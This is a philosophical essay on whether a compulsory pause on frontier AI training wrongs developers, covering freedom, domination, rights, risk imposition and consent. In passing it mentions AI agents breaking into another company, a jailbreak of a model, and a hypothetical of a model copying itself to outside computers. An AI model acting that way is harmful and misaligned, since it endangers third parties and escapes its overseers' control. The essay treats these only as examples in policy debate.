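The harm of 10 to the already-pausing developer in the last row is strange, because the order leaves the developer 20 points better off than it would have been without the order. Beckers and colleagues would call this a harm but not a *strict* harm. A self-driving car does the same kind of harm when it steers its passenger into a fence to avoid a worse crash.

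Some differences between the cells are factual. If the order bound only one developer, that developer would fall to 70, and the order would harm it on the temporal, hybrid and historical causal accounts. Evidence could also show that the board would have voted differently, that rivals would have paused, or that the order prevented an accident. Two people who share an account of harm but disagree about the unwilling developer are probably disagreeing about facts like these.

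Disagreements about whether lost growth is a harm, or whether getting what one wanted rules harm out, are about what "harm" means, so evidence about sales or board meetings cannot settle them. The choice of default raises both factual and conceptual questions. What a competent regulator would have done is partly a factual matter, but whether to compare the order with that is a conceptual one.

A judge may not need to settle what "harm" means. Suppose the company and the regulator agree that sales stayed at $20 billion and would have reached $30 billion without the order. The company calls the $10 billion difference a harm, and the regulator calls it a benefit the company did not receive. The judge can use either term and then ask whether the company had any claim to the money.

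## Being forced to do what one had already chosen

Most accounts of harm imply that a general order to pause does not harm a developer that would have paused anyway. The developer might still say that the decision was its to make, just as a woman whose neighbor walked around her flat uninvited can say that she had the right to decide who came in. To show that it was wronged, the developer has to show that the order made it less free even though it is doing what it planned, and that this loss of freedom mistreats it.

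### The man who is glad to stay

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, imagined that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has been longing to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays willingly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, Locke thinks the man stays voluntarily, because his own decision leads him to stay, but he isn't free. For Locke, someone is free to leave or stay only if he could do either one if he decided to. The man in the room couldn't leave if he tried.

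The developer that stopped on 1 April and received its order on 15 April is in much the same position. Its board has the pause it wants but can no longer end it.

Some scholars object that if the door is locked, the man's wish to stay can't be what keeps him there. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that his staying has two causes, his decision and the lock. This matters to a developer that wants credit for restraint. If the order were the only cause of the halt from 15 April onward, the company's pause would have ceased to be voluntary on that day. If the company's own decision is also a cause, it can truthfully say that it is still pausing by choice. The developer whose directors cancelled their meeting can't say this, because it stopped in order to obey.

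A legal order is weaker than a lock, since the company could still switch its computers on. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single six-month violation would cost at most about $1.8 billion in daily fines. A company with more than $100 billion in cash could pay that, if the fines were the only sanction. The Sanders–Casar bill's prison terms would be much closer to a lock. But even a fine takes away the developer's option to train without paying a penalty.

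### Doors one would not have tried

Thomas Hobbes, writing a few decades before Locke, held a rival view that sounds like common sense. He thought that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants to do. On that view, a locked door takes away the freedom only of people who want to go through it, so the order to pause leaves a developer who had already paused as free as before.

The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin came to reject this. He pictured freedom as a matter of how many doors are open to a person, whether or not the person wants to go through them. Philip Pettit, a contemporary political philosopher, develops Berlin's reason for this into an argument against Hobbes:

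1. Suppose that people are free in a choice as long as nobody blocks the option they prefer.
2. A prisoner wants to leave and can't, so he is unfree.
3. He works on himself until he would rather stay in his cell. The walls, the lock and the guards are the same as before.
4. By the first step, he is now free.

Nobody should accept the last step, because the prisoner has only learned to put up with being locked in. So the first step must be wrong, and a locked door makes people less free even if they would never have tried to open it.

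If this is right, the order makes a developer that had already chosen to pause less free. Otherwise a regulator could restore developers' freedom without changing the order, by persuading their boards that pausing was a good idea.

A follower of Hobbes could reply that the developer did not adapt its wishes to the order, since its board chose to pause before it knew of any order. That is a real difference from the prisoner, but it concerns how the developer came to want the pause and does not change the developer's options. Under the same order, a developer that had already chosen to pause and one that persuaded itself to want the pause afterward are equally unable to train.

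It is harder to say how much freedom the developer loses. Berlin didn't think people could measure freedom just by counting options, because some matter much more than others, both to the person and to society. A ban on whistling after midnight takes an option away from everyone but hardly matters. Frontier training is among the most important things an AI company could do. The option still matters to a company that has decided against training for six months, because its board might have wanted to reconsider in the third month.

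But even a serious loss of freedom need not be a wrong. Suppose a man swears off dueling, and the next week his town bans it. He has lost an option and, by Pettit's argument, some freedom, but the town hasn't wronged him or his neighbors who still want to duel. Berlin's doors can show that the order took something from the developer that had already paused, but not that the developer was entitled to keep it.

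### The person who can close the door

Pettit thinks Berlin's account of freedom has a version of the flaw in Hobbes's. If freedom requires only open doors, a prisoner could become free by flattering his guard into leaving every door open. But he would still depend on the guard's mood. So Pettit concludes that freedom also requires "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity.

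Pettit calls living under such a doorkeeper *domination*. His definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025), is that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices, with impunity and at will. The classic example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. All the slave's doors are open, but he is unfree because the master could close any of them tomorrow, and the slave will probably arrange his life to keep the master happy.

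A statute might let an official halt any company's training whenever he thinks best, without giving reasons and without appeal. Such an official would dominate every frontier developer in the country, including those he left alone, because he could interfere at will and nobody would hold him to account. He would also dominate a developer that would have paused anyway, since its plans have no effect on his power. Ordering that developer to pause would add little to its complaint, because he already dominated it before he gave the order.

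Now suppose the legislature has set down in advance what justifies a halt, the rule applies to every developer, and the official must publish his reasons and defend them before an independent court. He can still interfere, but not at will or with impunity. On Pettit's view, such a law restricts people without dominating them, provided they also share control over the lawmakers. Companies can't vote, but their owners and staff can if they are citizens, and large AI companies have at least as much access to legislators as anyone else. So if the pause comes about this way, a developer that would have paused anyway can't complain of domination, and neither can an unwilling one.

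The three views give these results for a developer that would have paused anyway:

| What freedom requires | Order under a general law with review | Order at an official's discretion | Discretion that the official never uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| That nobody blocks the preferred option (Hobbes) | As free as before | As free as before | As free as before |
| That doors are open, wanted or not (Berlin) | Less free | Less free | As free as before |
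| That nobody has unchecked power (Pettit) | Restricted but not dominated | Dominated | Dominated |

Real powers fall between the two extremes. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials would be far from free to act at will, though the bill's provisional orders would be more discretionary than its final ones. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop everyone by statute, so no official would choose whom to stop. But officials would have some control over when the pause ended, since a president who disliked AI companies could prolong it by leaving posts in the new department empty.

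The suspension of Fable 5 looks worse on this test. Anthropic says that the directive gave no details of the government's concern, and Commerce lifted the controls after the company had made several promises about its conduct. Even if the promises were sensible, a company that doesn't know what an official objects to has a strong reason to offer whatever might please him, as people do under a master. The government did act under existing export-control law, so its power was at least partly checked.

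Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whom Hamilton mentions as defenders of freedom as non-interference, think that Berlin's doors can explain what is wrong with having a kind master without a separate idea of domination. Roughly, they reply that we should count combinations of options. The slave may be able to go for a walk, and able to insult his master, but he can't insult his master and then go for a walk. A developer under a discretionary regulator may likewise be able to train, and able to criticize the regulator in public, but perhaps not both. This seems to explain much of what is bad about discretion, but it makes the loss depend on how likely the regulator is to retaliate, whereas Pettit thinks that the slave of a reliably kind master is still a slave.

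Jonah Goldwater also defends the older view. He argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. He counts government regulation as interference too, but says that protection from greater interference may outweigh it. With a pause, that greater interference might be an attack by another company's AI agents, like the one on Hugging Face. An order to all developers could then leave a developer that had already chosen to pause freer overall. An order that stopped only that developer would give it no such protection, since its rivals would keep training as they would have without the order.

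Defenders of a pause can use Pettit's ideas too. Hamilton applies them to technology companies, which he thinks dominate their users through advertising and social media algorithms that users can't hold to account. One might say the same of a developer that decides by itself how much risk everyone else will bear. This doesn't quite fit Pettit's definition, because he counts interference as unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and developers don't train models for that purpose. But the public is exposed to a decision it can't check, which is close to the developer's objection to the discretionary official.

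### The harmless intruder

Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher, gives a different argument that people can be wronged without being harmed. Suppose he lets himself into your house while you are at work and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, does no damage, and leaves no trace, and you never find out. Ripstein thinks that he has plainly wronged you, and that the harm principle can't explain why.

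The harm principle is John Stuart Mill's rule that society may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. *Beyond the Harm Principle* (Ripstein 2006) proposes replacing it with a *sovereignty principle*, after Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign "over himself, over his body and mind". Under this principle, what belongs to you is yours to use for your own purposes. An intruder who uses your bed for a purpose of his own wrongs you, even if you weren't going to use it that afternoon. A court might recognize such a wrong by awarding a token sum.

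The already-pausing developer would like to say the same about its idle computers. The comparison faces several difficulties, and they are not equally serious.

Ripstein's intruder uses your bed, while a regulator that orders a pause only restricts what developers may do with their own computers. But the sovereignty principle also covers people who stop you from using what is yours. A closer parallel to the order than the nap is a stranger who changes the locks on your holiday cottage for a weekend while you are abroad, and changes them back before you return. He hasn't used the cottage or left you worse off, yet he seems to have wronged you in much the same way as the intruder.

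A data center is also much less personal than a bedroom, and the nap is so objectionable partly because the intruder was in your bed. But Ripstein's argument doesn't depend on privacy. Someone who secretly borrows a delivery company's van overnight and returns it with a full tank has wronged somebody, though the company has no private life. If a company's rights exist only to serve people, as List argues, the borrower has ultimately wronged the people whom the company's control of its vans protects.

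The greatest difficulty is that frontier training may endanger other people. Just before his sentence about sovereignty, Mill says that people answer to society for conduct that concerns others. Ripstein's principle likewise marks out a sphere in which you answer only to yourself. Using your own bed for an afternoon falls well inside that sphere, but a training run that might produce a system capable of attacking other companies falls outside it. Suppose an inspector finds a gas leak and seals your cottage while you are abroad. He has kept you out of your property just as the stranger did, but few people would say that he has wronged you, because you were never entitled to expose your neighbors to the risk of an explosion.

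The developer can answer that it wasn't going to train anyway, so there was no danger to prevent. This gives it a reason to think the pause was unnecessary in its case, but it is a weak complaint. A town that bans dueling doesn't need to exempt a man who has sworn it off, even though he is no danger to anyone. An exemption would also be hard to administer, because a regulator can't easily tell which developers would have kept their word. The complaint is stronger if the training run would have been harmless, because then the regulator has kept the developer from doing something that was the developer's business alone.

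*Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* argues that neither the sovereignty principle nor the harm principle is a valid limit on criminal law, though both contain some truth. It also distinguishes whether conduct is harmful from whether forbidding it prevents harm. A defender of Mill could use that distinction to explain why the law may forbid the nap. This nap harms nobody, but if the law allowed such visits, nobody could feel secure at home. Likewise, one baseless order to a developer that had already stopped might do no damage, but a state that let officials issue baseless orders would do a great deal.

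Whichever principle is right, the developer's earlier choice to pause seems to matter less than either side might expect. Suppose a man has agreed to donate a kidney next month, and a surgeon takes it tonight while he sleeps. The surgeon seriously wrongs him, even though he had chosen to give up the kidney, because taking it required his permission at the time. A town that bans dueling doesn't wrong a man who has already given it up, because the town never needed his permission. The cases differ in whose decision it was. If frontier training is the developer's decision alone, an order to pause wrongs the developer even though it had already decided to stop, but if the public may forbid such training, the order wrongs neither this developer nor an unwilling one by stopping them.

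### Do people mind when the order costs them nothing?

Some economic experiments come close to the case of a redundant order. In Kosfeld and Falk (2006), *The Hidden Costs of Control*, students played a game in pairs. One student, the agent, started with 120 points, and the other, the principal, with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice open or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. Agents said in advance what they would give in each case.

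A selfish agent gives nothing when free and only the minimum when the principal imposes one, so a principal facing selfish agents always does better by imposing it. But most agents gave less when controlled. With a minimum of 5, they gave an average of about 25 points when free and 12 when controlled. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5, and with a minimum of 20 they were nearly the same. An agent who was going to give 23 points anyway loses nothing when someone forbids him to give fewer than 10. Many agents in that position still gave less, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the control as a sign of distrust.

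The agents seem to have minded the principal's decision more than the limit itself. In another version, the experimenters built the minimum of 10 into the rules, and agents gave more than when a principal chose to impose it. This suggests that a developer might resent a general statute less than an order that names that developer.

The size of the effect is doubtful. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students in all. They mostly found much smaller hidden costs, usually too small to make control a bad choice for the principal. So some people do react against a limit that costs them nothing, but the original averages are a poor guide to how strongly they react.

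Those agents may have been angry at the distrust rather than attached to making the decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure that attachment separately. Their participants could make a decision about a risky project themselves or hand it to a partner. Each participant stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner on the project before handing over the decision. At that level of effort, the participant should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

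The experimenters then turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and payoffs but no decision attached, and asked each participant what guaranteed sum they would accept instead of each lottery. People who cared only about results would have valued the two lotteries equally, but on average participants valued the one that matched giving up the decision about 17% more. So they had been sacrificing money to keep control of the decision, and a large majority placed some value on deciding for its own sake.

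The 17% figure comes from people playing for small sums and shows what they wanted, not what anyone owed them, so it should not be added to a developer's claim for a lost training run. The participants' decisions also affected their partners' earnings, so some of what they valued may have been power over another person. Hardly anyone thinks they have a right to such power, even though plenty of people would pay for it. A preference for deciding can explain why an order to pause would annoy a board that had already decided to, and a considerate regulator would take that preference into account. But a town that forbids a duel doesn't wrong the would-be duelist, even if he hates being told what to do.

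The experiments also don't show that companies share the preference. A 2020 experiment gave decision rights to teams. Teams that agreed easily valued the rights much less than individuals did, and often not measurably at all, while teams that had trouble agreeing valued them very highly. Laboratory teams are not boards of directors, but if the result carries over, a board that had calmly agreed to pause would care little about who made the final decision, while one that had only just voted to pause after months of argument might care a great deal.

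## Whether developers have a right that the order violates

To show that an order wronged it, a developer has to show more than a loss. According to *In defense of no one* (Bowen, 2025), people generally hold that you wrong someone only if you infringe or violate their rights, although some think that breaking other duties you owe them can be enough. The question is then whether the developer had a right to go on training.

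### No claim, or an overridden one

The regulator could be justified either because the developer never had a claim to be left alone or because it had one that something more important overrode.

In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, Spafford (2025) explains the difference with a case adapted from Joel Feinberg. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard saves her life by breaking a window to get into an empty cabin. Almost everyone agrees that she may do this. One explanation is that the owner's right to keep people out never covered people who would otherwise die. Another is that the owner does have a claim against her, but her survival matters more. Defenders of the second explanation point out that she seems to owe the owner for the window, which would be odd if he had no claim that she leave it alone.

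Shafer-Landau defends the view that rights have built-in exceptions. He reports Feinberg's objection that nobody has fully specified even one right in this way, so we would not know which rights we have. Judith Thomson objects that such rights would explain nothing, because we would have to decide whether the hiker may break in before we could say what the owner's right covers.

Whether developers have no claim or an overridden one affects how a regulator should behave. A developer with no claim is like the old baker who loses customers to a better bakery, and nobody owes him an explanation. If the claim is overridden, the developer is like the cabin owner. The hiker must do no more damage than necessary and leave when the storm ends. If she stays another week, she wrongs the owner even though she was right to break in.

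Philosophers often say that the hiker *infringes* the owner's right but doesn't *violate* it, because she has sufficient justification. They disagree about whether she still wrongs him. A philosopher interviewed in 3:16 AM's *On Permissible Killing* says that on the standard view she does, but finds that view problematic. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* quotes Feinberg's definition, on which wronging someone requires unjustifiable and inexcusable conduct. That definition seems closer to how people would react here. If the hiker pays for the window and thanks the owner, he seems to have nothing left to complain about. Likewise, a justified order probably doesn't wrong the developer, but a regulator that keeps it in force for no reason does.

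### What a developer can claim

Property and contract support a developer's claim to train AI in ways that leave other people reasonably safe. The developer owns or rents its computers, and its staff and suppliers have agreed to work with it. It doesn't need anyone else's approval to run its payroll, so it can ask why it should need approval for a training run. But property rights don't let an owner put others in serious danger, which is why the cottage owner can't insist on keeping a gas leak that might kill the neighbors. Contracts have the same limit. Two people don't gain a right to burn tires beside a third person's house by agreeing to do it.

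Training is also research, and US law makes it hard for the government to suppress research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses two cases in which the government sought a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case, it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing classified Defense Department research. In a later case, it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter on the same subject. The paper argues that a restraint on AI research would survive in court only with hard evidence of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and that in 2025 nobody had demonstrated that AI was destructive in the way that nuclear weapons were. The government could now cite the hack of Hugging Face, which happened after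 the paper was published, though the hack did far less damage than a hydrogen bomb would.

But those cases were about publishing. A chemist may be free to write about explosives, but she isn't free to make them in her apartment, and a training run is more like making something than writing about it. During a halt, a developer's researchers could still publish, work on theory and criticize the regulator.

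Freedom of inquiry is a stronger objection to the measures that might accompany a halt than to the halt itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold and also restrict research that undermines the threshold, such as work on general AI capabilities or on distributed training (spreading one training run across many sites). The research restrictions could cover mathematics done on paper, and a regulator would need a much better reason to stop that than to switch off a data center.

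Free-market critics of a pause start from the liberal presumption that people may act as they choose until someone justifies stopping them. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the burden of proof is on those who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. It also warns that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. When a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole replied in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that existing law covers many AI harms. They wanted new rules to respond to "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". The libertarian magazine Reason argued that people make new technologies safe by trial and error.

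The presumption seems right, but it only puts the burden of proof on the regulator, who can meet it with good evidence. Trial and error also works only if enough people survive the errors to learn from them. Steam boilers exploded for decades while engineers learned to build better ones. Most AI failures can be learned from in the same way, but the ones that motivate a forced pause might not be.

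Some of the critics' arguments aren't about the developer's rights. If a pause delays a cancer treatment or helps China catch up, that is a reason against the pause, but patients and citizens have the most at stake. The developer can use these arguments to show that an order is unjustified, but they don't give the developer a claim of its own. The danger of tyranny also threatens everybody, and it is a stronger reason against an indefinite global ban than against a six-month national order.

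### The people who never agreed to the risk

A dangerous training run could harm people who have never heard of the developer, so Mill's harm principle would allow the state to stop it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, starting from the right to life, which several human rights treaties protect. If so, a regulator that allows a dangerous run for fear of wronging the developer may wrong the public instead.

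Libertarian principles can also support stopping developers, even though libertarians are usually suspicious of regulators. If a factory fills your air with lead dust, its owner should have to pay for the damage or stop. Someone who might cause more damage than they can pay for should buy insurance. A hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing a loss ten times their wealth can cover it by pooling their money. A frontier developer might cause a loss that no pool could cover, and limited liability means that its investors would lose only their stakes. On this argument, it is a form of theft for the developer to keep the gains if a training run goes well but leave other people with the losses if it goes badly.

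Ordinary insurance wouldn't help if everybody died, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Developers would have to pay people in advance for accepting the risk. Suppose a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States, and each of about 340 million residents would accept $10,000 for that risk, which amounts to valuing a life at $10 million. The developer would owe $3.4 trillion before starting the run. At that rate, all $131.8 billion of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover a risk of about 1 in 26,000.

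Nobody knows the real probability, so nobody could accurately calculate what a developer owes. Some people would refuse at any price, while others would pay for the run to go ahead because they hope AI will cure them. Under this argument, though, a developer that could show its run carried a 1 in 10 million risk would owe $340 million, which a large company could afford, and it would then have a right to train. The argument rules out training only by developers that can't pay for the danger they create, which may or may not be all of them.

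### Whether a mere risk is enough

A developer could answer that it hasn't hurt anyone and probably never will. Rowe agrees that a risk is not itself a harm. In one of his cases, a lottery machine points a gun at Adam without his noticing, and the gun will fire if the machine draws ball 13. If someone could predict perfectly that it would draw a different ball, Adam's guardian would have no reason to pay to remove the risk. Rowe still thinks the person who starts the machine acts wrongly. So even if risks aren't harms, the state may not have to wait for someone to get hurt.

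It is hard to say how much risk is too much. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick's question about how slight a probability of harm can violate someone's rights. If any increase in risk violated rights, nobody could drive through a town without violating the rights of the people who live there. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that a right against risk seems untenable unless someone can say which threshold matters.

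Smith (2024) shows in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* why a probability threshold doesn't work. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 six-shot revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000, but bystanders may still use force to stop him. Making toast also carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbor, but nobody may use force to stop that.

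A threshold for individual risk also causes problems when many people are at risk. In a case that Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbor, who would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful amount. Or he can dump it in a river used by a million people, who would each have a 1 in a million chance. A threshold between those two figures would allow him to use the river but not the pond, although there is about a 63% chance that at least one person at the river will be exposed. A developer whose system slightly endangers everybody is like the man at the river, so the small risk to each person doesn't excuse it.

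Smith suggests that we also ask whether the harm would need a special explanation. If the toast killed the neighbor, we would look for one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the revolver killed the stranger, we wouldn't need one, since the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. On Smith's view, harm that needs no special explanation is a normal result, and we have a right that others not do things to us that would have harm as a normal result, however improbable that harm is.

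Smith's test seems to give different answers for different AI dangers. A few years ago, if an AI system had broken into another company during a test, people would have demanded a special explanation. After the hack of Hugging Face, another break-in would need much less explaining. Most developers would say that human extinction would still need a long explanation. Their critics would reply that nobody understands how these systems come to pursue the goals they do, so it wouldn't be surprising if one turned on people. If the developers are right, Smith's test supports a right against break-ins more clearly than a right against the worst disasters, and the argument for preventing those disasters has to rely on how many people would die. Smith's view is compatible with a separate right against highly probable harms, but that right wouldn't cover improbable disasters, which remain the hardest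 case.

The encyclopedia suggests that people may impose risks on each other as part of a fair exchange. For example, you may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way. Frontier training doesn't fit this account well, because a few companies create the risk and almost nobody else can create a comparable one. The public does get useful products in return, and perhaps medicines later, but nobody has asked the public whether the exchange is fair. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, so a vote by an elected legislature may be the closest a large society can get to it.

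So the developer seems to have a limited claim. It may train if doing so leaves others reasonably safe, and the public has a say in what counts as reasonably safe.

### Conditions for a justified order

The regulator is therefore in a similar position to the hiker and needs evidence of danger, but not proof. According to the encyclopedia, the precautionary principle allows governments to act when it is scientifically reasonable to suspect a danger that the evidence doesn't yet establish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk as an unsolved problem, so a regulator has no agreed threshold to apply. It can at least publish its own standard before applying it to anyone.

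The order also has to be necessary. If tests or extra safeguards would reduce the danger as much, the regulator should require those instead. The regulator should also have some reason to expect the pause to help. A six-month pause would burden the developer heavily and achieve very little if nobody did any safety work during it, or if foreign developers built the same system in the meantime.

An order is proportionate if it restricts what is dangerous and nothing else. The regime in *The Closing Window* would let people keep using existing models, on the grounds that these aren't catastrophically dangerous, and would require monitoring if later models were. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow narrow AI systems for biology and medicine even during a long moratorium.

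That paper proposes lifting the halt once humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. This is a sensible goal, but if meeting it is the only way to end the halt, a developer could wait forever for proof that nobody is required to seek. An expiry date would make the regulator justify the halt again before extending it.

The regulator should also treat similar companies alike, and someone independent should be able to examine the evidence and end the order. The table compares two of the bills with the Fable 5 directive. Most of the information about the directive comes from Anthropic.

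| Condition | FRONTIER Act order | Sanders–Casar pause | Fable 5 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A general judgment by Congress | Verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |
| Necessity | Depends on the case | Stops all covered training, even where a milder rule might work | Doubtful, since new safeguards were enough to end it |
| Proportion | Named models and some later ones | All covered systems, including fine-tuning for safety | Two models, but in effect every customer |
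| Equal treatment | One developer at a time | Every developer in the country | One company |
| Time limit | 90 days, renewable with a new finding | No fixed date | None that Anthropic mentions |
| Review | Hearing on request for a provisional order | Ordinary courts | No hearing that Anthropic mentions |

These conditions don't all have to be met at the start. In an emergency, a regulator may have to act first and hold the hearing afterward, just as the hiker can't phone the owner from the blizzard. But the regulator needs evidence before it acts, because without evidence it has no reason to think there is an emergency.

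Whether the directive was necessary is debatable. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions and sent them to a weaker model. A warning with a deadline might have produced the same result without a shutdown. But Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial, so it might not have hurried to add the safeguards.

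### An order that proves needless

Some orders turn out to be needless only because the training run, though as risky as the regulator thought, would by luck have ended safely. In those cases the developer has no complaint. Similarly, a man who plays Russian roulette with a stranger can't complain about being tackled just because the chamber turns out to have been empty.

An order based on false evidence is harder to judge. Imagine that logs appear to show a model copying itself to outside computers. The regulator checks them as carefully as it can and orders a 90-day halt. A month later, an engineer discovers that the logs came from a mislabeled simulation and that the model was harmless.

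Spafford discusses similar mistakes. In one case, a computer glitch sends an email in your name that gives someone permission to do something harmful to you, and they reasonably believe it. In another, a woman's car breaks down and she asks a stranger for help. The stranger knocks her out, mistaking her for her identical twin, who, unknown to her, is a murderer on a killing spree. Spafford thinks the people who make these mistakes are blameless, but that they still wrong their victims, who have done nothing to lose their claims.

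On this view, the regulator blamelessly wrongs the developer with the mislabeled logs. But the developer isn't quite like the woman with the twin, because it built the model, ran the simulation and produced the logs. If it believed the logs too, it would have been wrong to carry on training. Rowe says that if a woman fires a revolver at Adam, reasonably believing it is loaded, she wrongs him even if it contains only a blank. Similarly, a developer that believed the logs would have had no right to gamble with other people's lives, even though there was no danger.

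The verdict should therefore depend on where the mistake came from. If the developer's own records misled everyone, the order probably didn't wrong it. If a rival forged the logs, or the developer had proof that they were wrong and nobody would look at it, the developer is much closer to the woman with the twin. Either way, the regulator has to lift the order once it learns the truth. The remaining 60 days would be like the hiker's extra week in the cabin. (Whether the public should pay for the first 30 is a question about compensation, on which Nozick has a well-known view.)

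### An order that spares a favored company

On a road where everyone speeds, a police officer stops only the drivers with a rival football team's sticker. None of those drivers had a right to speed, but they still have a complaint, because the officer used a power meant for road safety to act on a personal grudge.

A developer can object to unequal treatment even if it had no right to train. Suppose two companies are about to train equally dangerous models, and the regulator stops only one because the other's founder gave money to the president. The stopped company can demand that the rule apply to both. Stopping the other company would fully answer this complaint, even though the first company still couldn't train.

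Favoritism can also remove the reason for the order. If the spared company builds the same system, the public is in nearly as much danger as before, and the regulator has heavily burdened the developer for little gain in safety. The order may then wrong the developer both by singling it out and by stopping its work.

An order that names one company can be fair. The regulator may have evidence about only one model, or it may be starting with the most dangerous. Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases across the industry. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government needed a reason for treating the two companies differently.

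There were grounds to suspect a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to supply a model without safeguards against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But a different department issued the directive, and Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that two weeks later OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration. This makes a grudge a less likely explanation. The treatment was still unequal, because OpenAI delayed the wide release of a new model while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers were already using.

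### Developers that asked for binding rules

Several developers have publicly supported binding rules, so it can seem hypocritical for them to object when a regulator imposes one. The regulator might go further and say that they consented to it.

According to Spafford's survey, some philosophers think consenting means having a certain attitude, such as intending that the other person do the thing. Others think it requires communicating something, and some combine the two. Anthropic didn't consent to the June directive on any of these views, because it had supported a different process. The Russian news site The Insider, in *Власти США потребовали от Anthropic закрыть иностранцам доступ к двум ИИ-моделям*, points out that Anthropic had earlier called for slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, but calling for a general slowdown doesn't give a particular official permission to withdraw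 a particular product.

A harder case is one in which Congress halts frontier training by every company, on terms a developer proposed. The developer wanted this and said so, which looks like consent on either view. But people can usually withdraw consent, and the developer couldn't escape the law by changing its mind. Similarly, a woman who campaigned for a higher income tax owes it because the legislature passed it, not because she campaigned, and she still owes it if she later regrets her support.

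Someone who campaigned for a tax by arguing that its rate was fair can't easily call the rate unjust when her bill comes, unless she has learned something new. She can still complain if the tax office miscalculates what she owes. Similarly, a developer that asked for a halt has weakened its objection to being halted, but not its objection to false evidence, favoritism or a canceled hearing.

The conditional developer certainly hasn't agreed to a rule that binds it alone. Someone who petitions for a ban on watering gardens during a drought hasn't agreed to be the only one who stops. She is willing to stop because everyone else would too, and together they would save enough water to matter. In the earlier scoring, if rivals would otherwise have trained, a general order raises the conditional developer's score from 75 to 85, while an order that binds only this developer lowers it to 50. A regulator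 can't cite the developer's support for a general order to justify one that binds only that developer.

It also matters who asked for regulation. When OpenAI called for mandatory testing, it didn't speak for a start-up that can't afford the tests. A chief executive's essay doesn't show that the board agreed, let alone the investors.

Consent to an order that stops only one company would have to be much more specific. A developer might accept a license that lets the regulator suspend its training whether or not its rivals stop. That looks like real consent if the developer could have trained without the license. If the law requires the license, accepting it shows only that the developer preferred training on those terms to not training at all.

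## Whether restrictions on having children are a fair comparison

A woman who has decided never to have children has a minor operation, and the surgeon sterilizes her without asking. He hasn't deprived her of any child she would have had, and her life may go just as she planned. Almost everyone would still say that he seriously wronged her.

A developer that would have paused anyway could use her case to argue as follows:

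1. Sterilizing a woman without her consent wrongs her even if she would never have had children.
2. It wrongs her because it takes away her decision about whether to create a new agent (a being that can form goals and act on them).
3. A forced pause takes away a developer's decision about whether to create a new agent.
4. So a forced pause wrongs a developer even if it would not have trained anything.

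Comparing a forced pause to restrictions on having children seems to help the developer's case more than comparing it to a stolen kidney or a ban on dueling, because having children and training AI both bring new agents into the world. Most people also think the state should almost never interfere with reproduction. The argument would cover the unwilling, already-pausing and conditional developers, since it doesn't depend on what any of them would have done.

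The first premise is true. The third is at least arguable, given that AI agents have already hacked a company. The second is doubtful, because sterilization might be wrong for reasons unrelated to creating agents.

### What makes compelled sterilization wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) describes two grounds for a right to have children without interference. One is people's right to control their own bodies and make certain important decisions for themselves. The other is their strong interest in creating a child, giving birth and being a parent. The legal scholar John Robertson relied on this interest to defend *procreative liberty*, the freedom to decide whether to have offspring, according to Hurley's review of his 1994 book *Children of Choice*.

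A third ground is equal standing. Many countries have sterilized people by force to control their populations or supposedly to improve them, and in the United States these programs fell disproportionately on women of color. A state that does this treats some citizens as people it would rather have fewer of, which insults even those among them who never wanted children.

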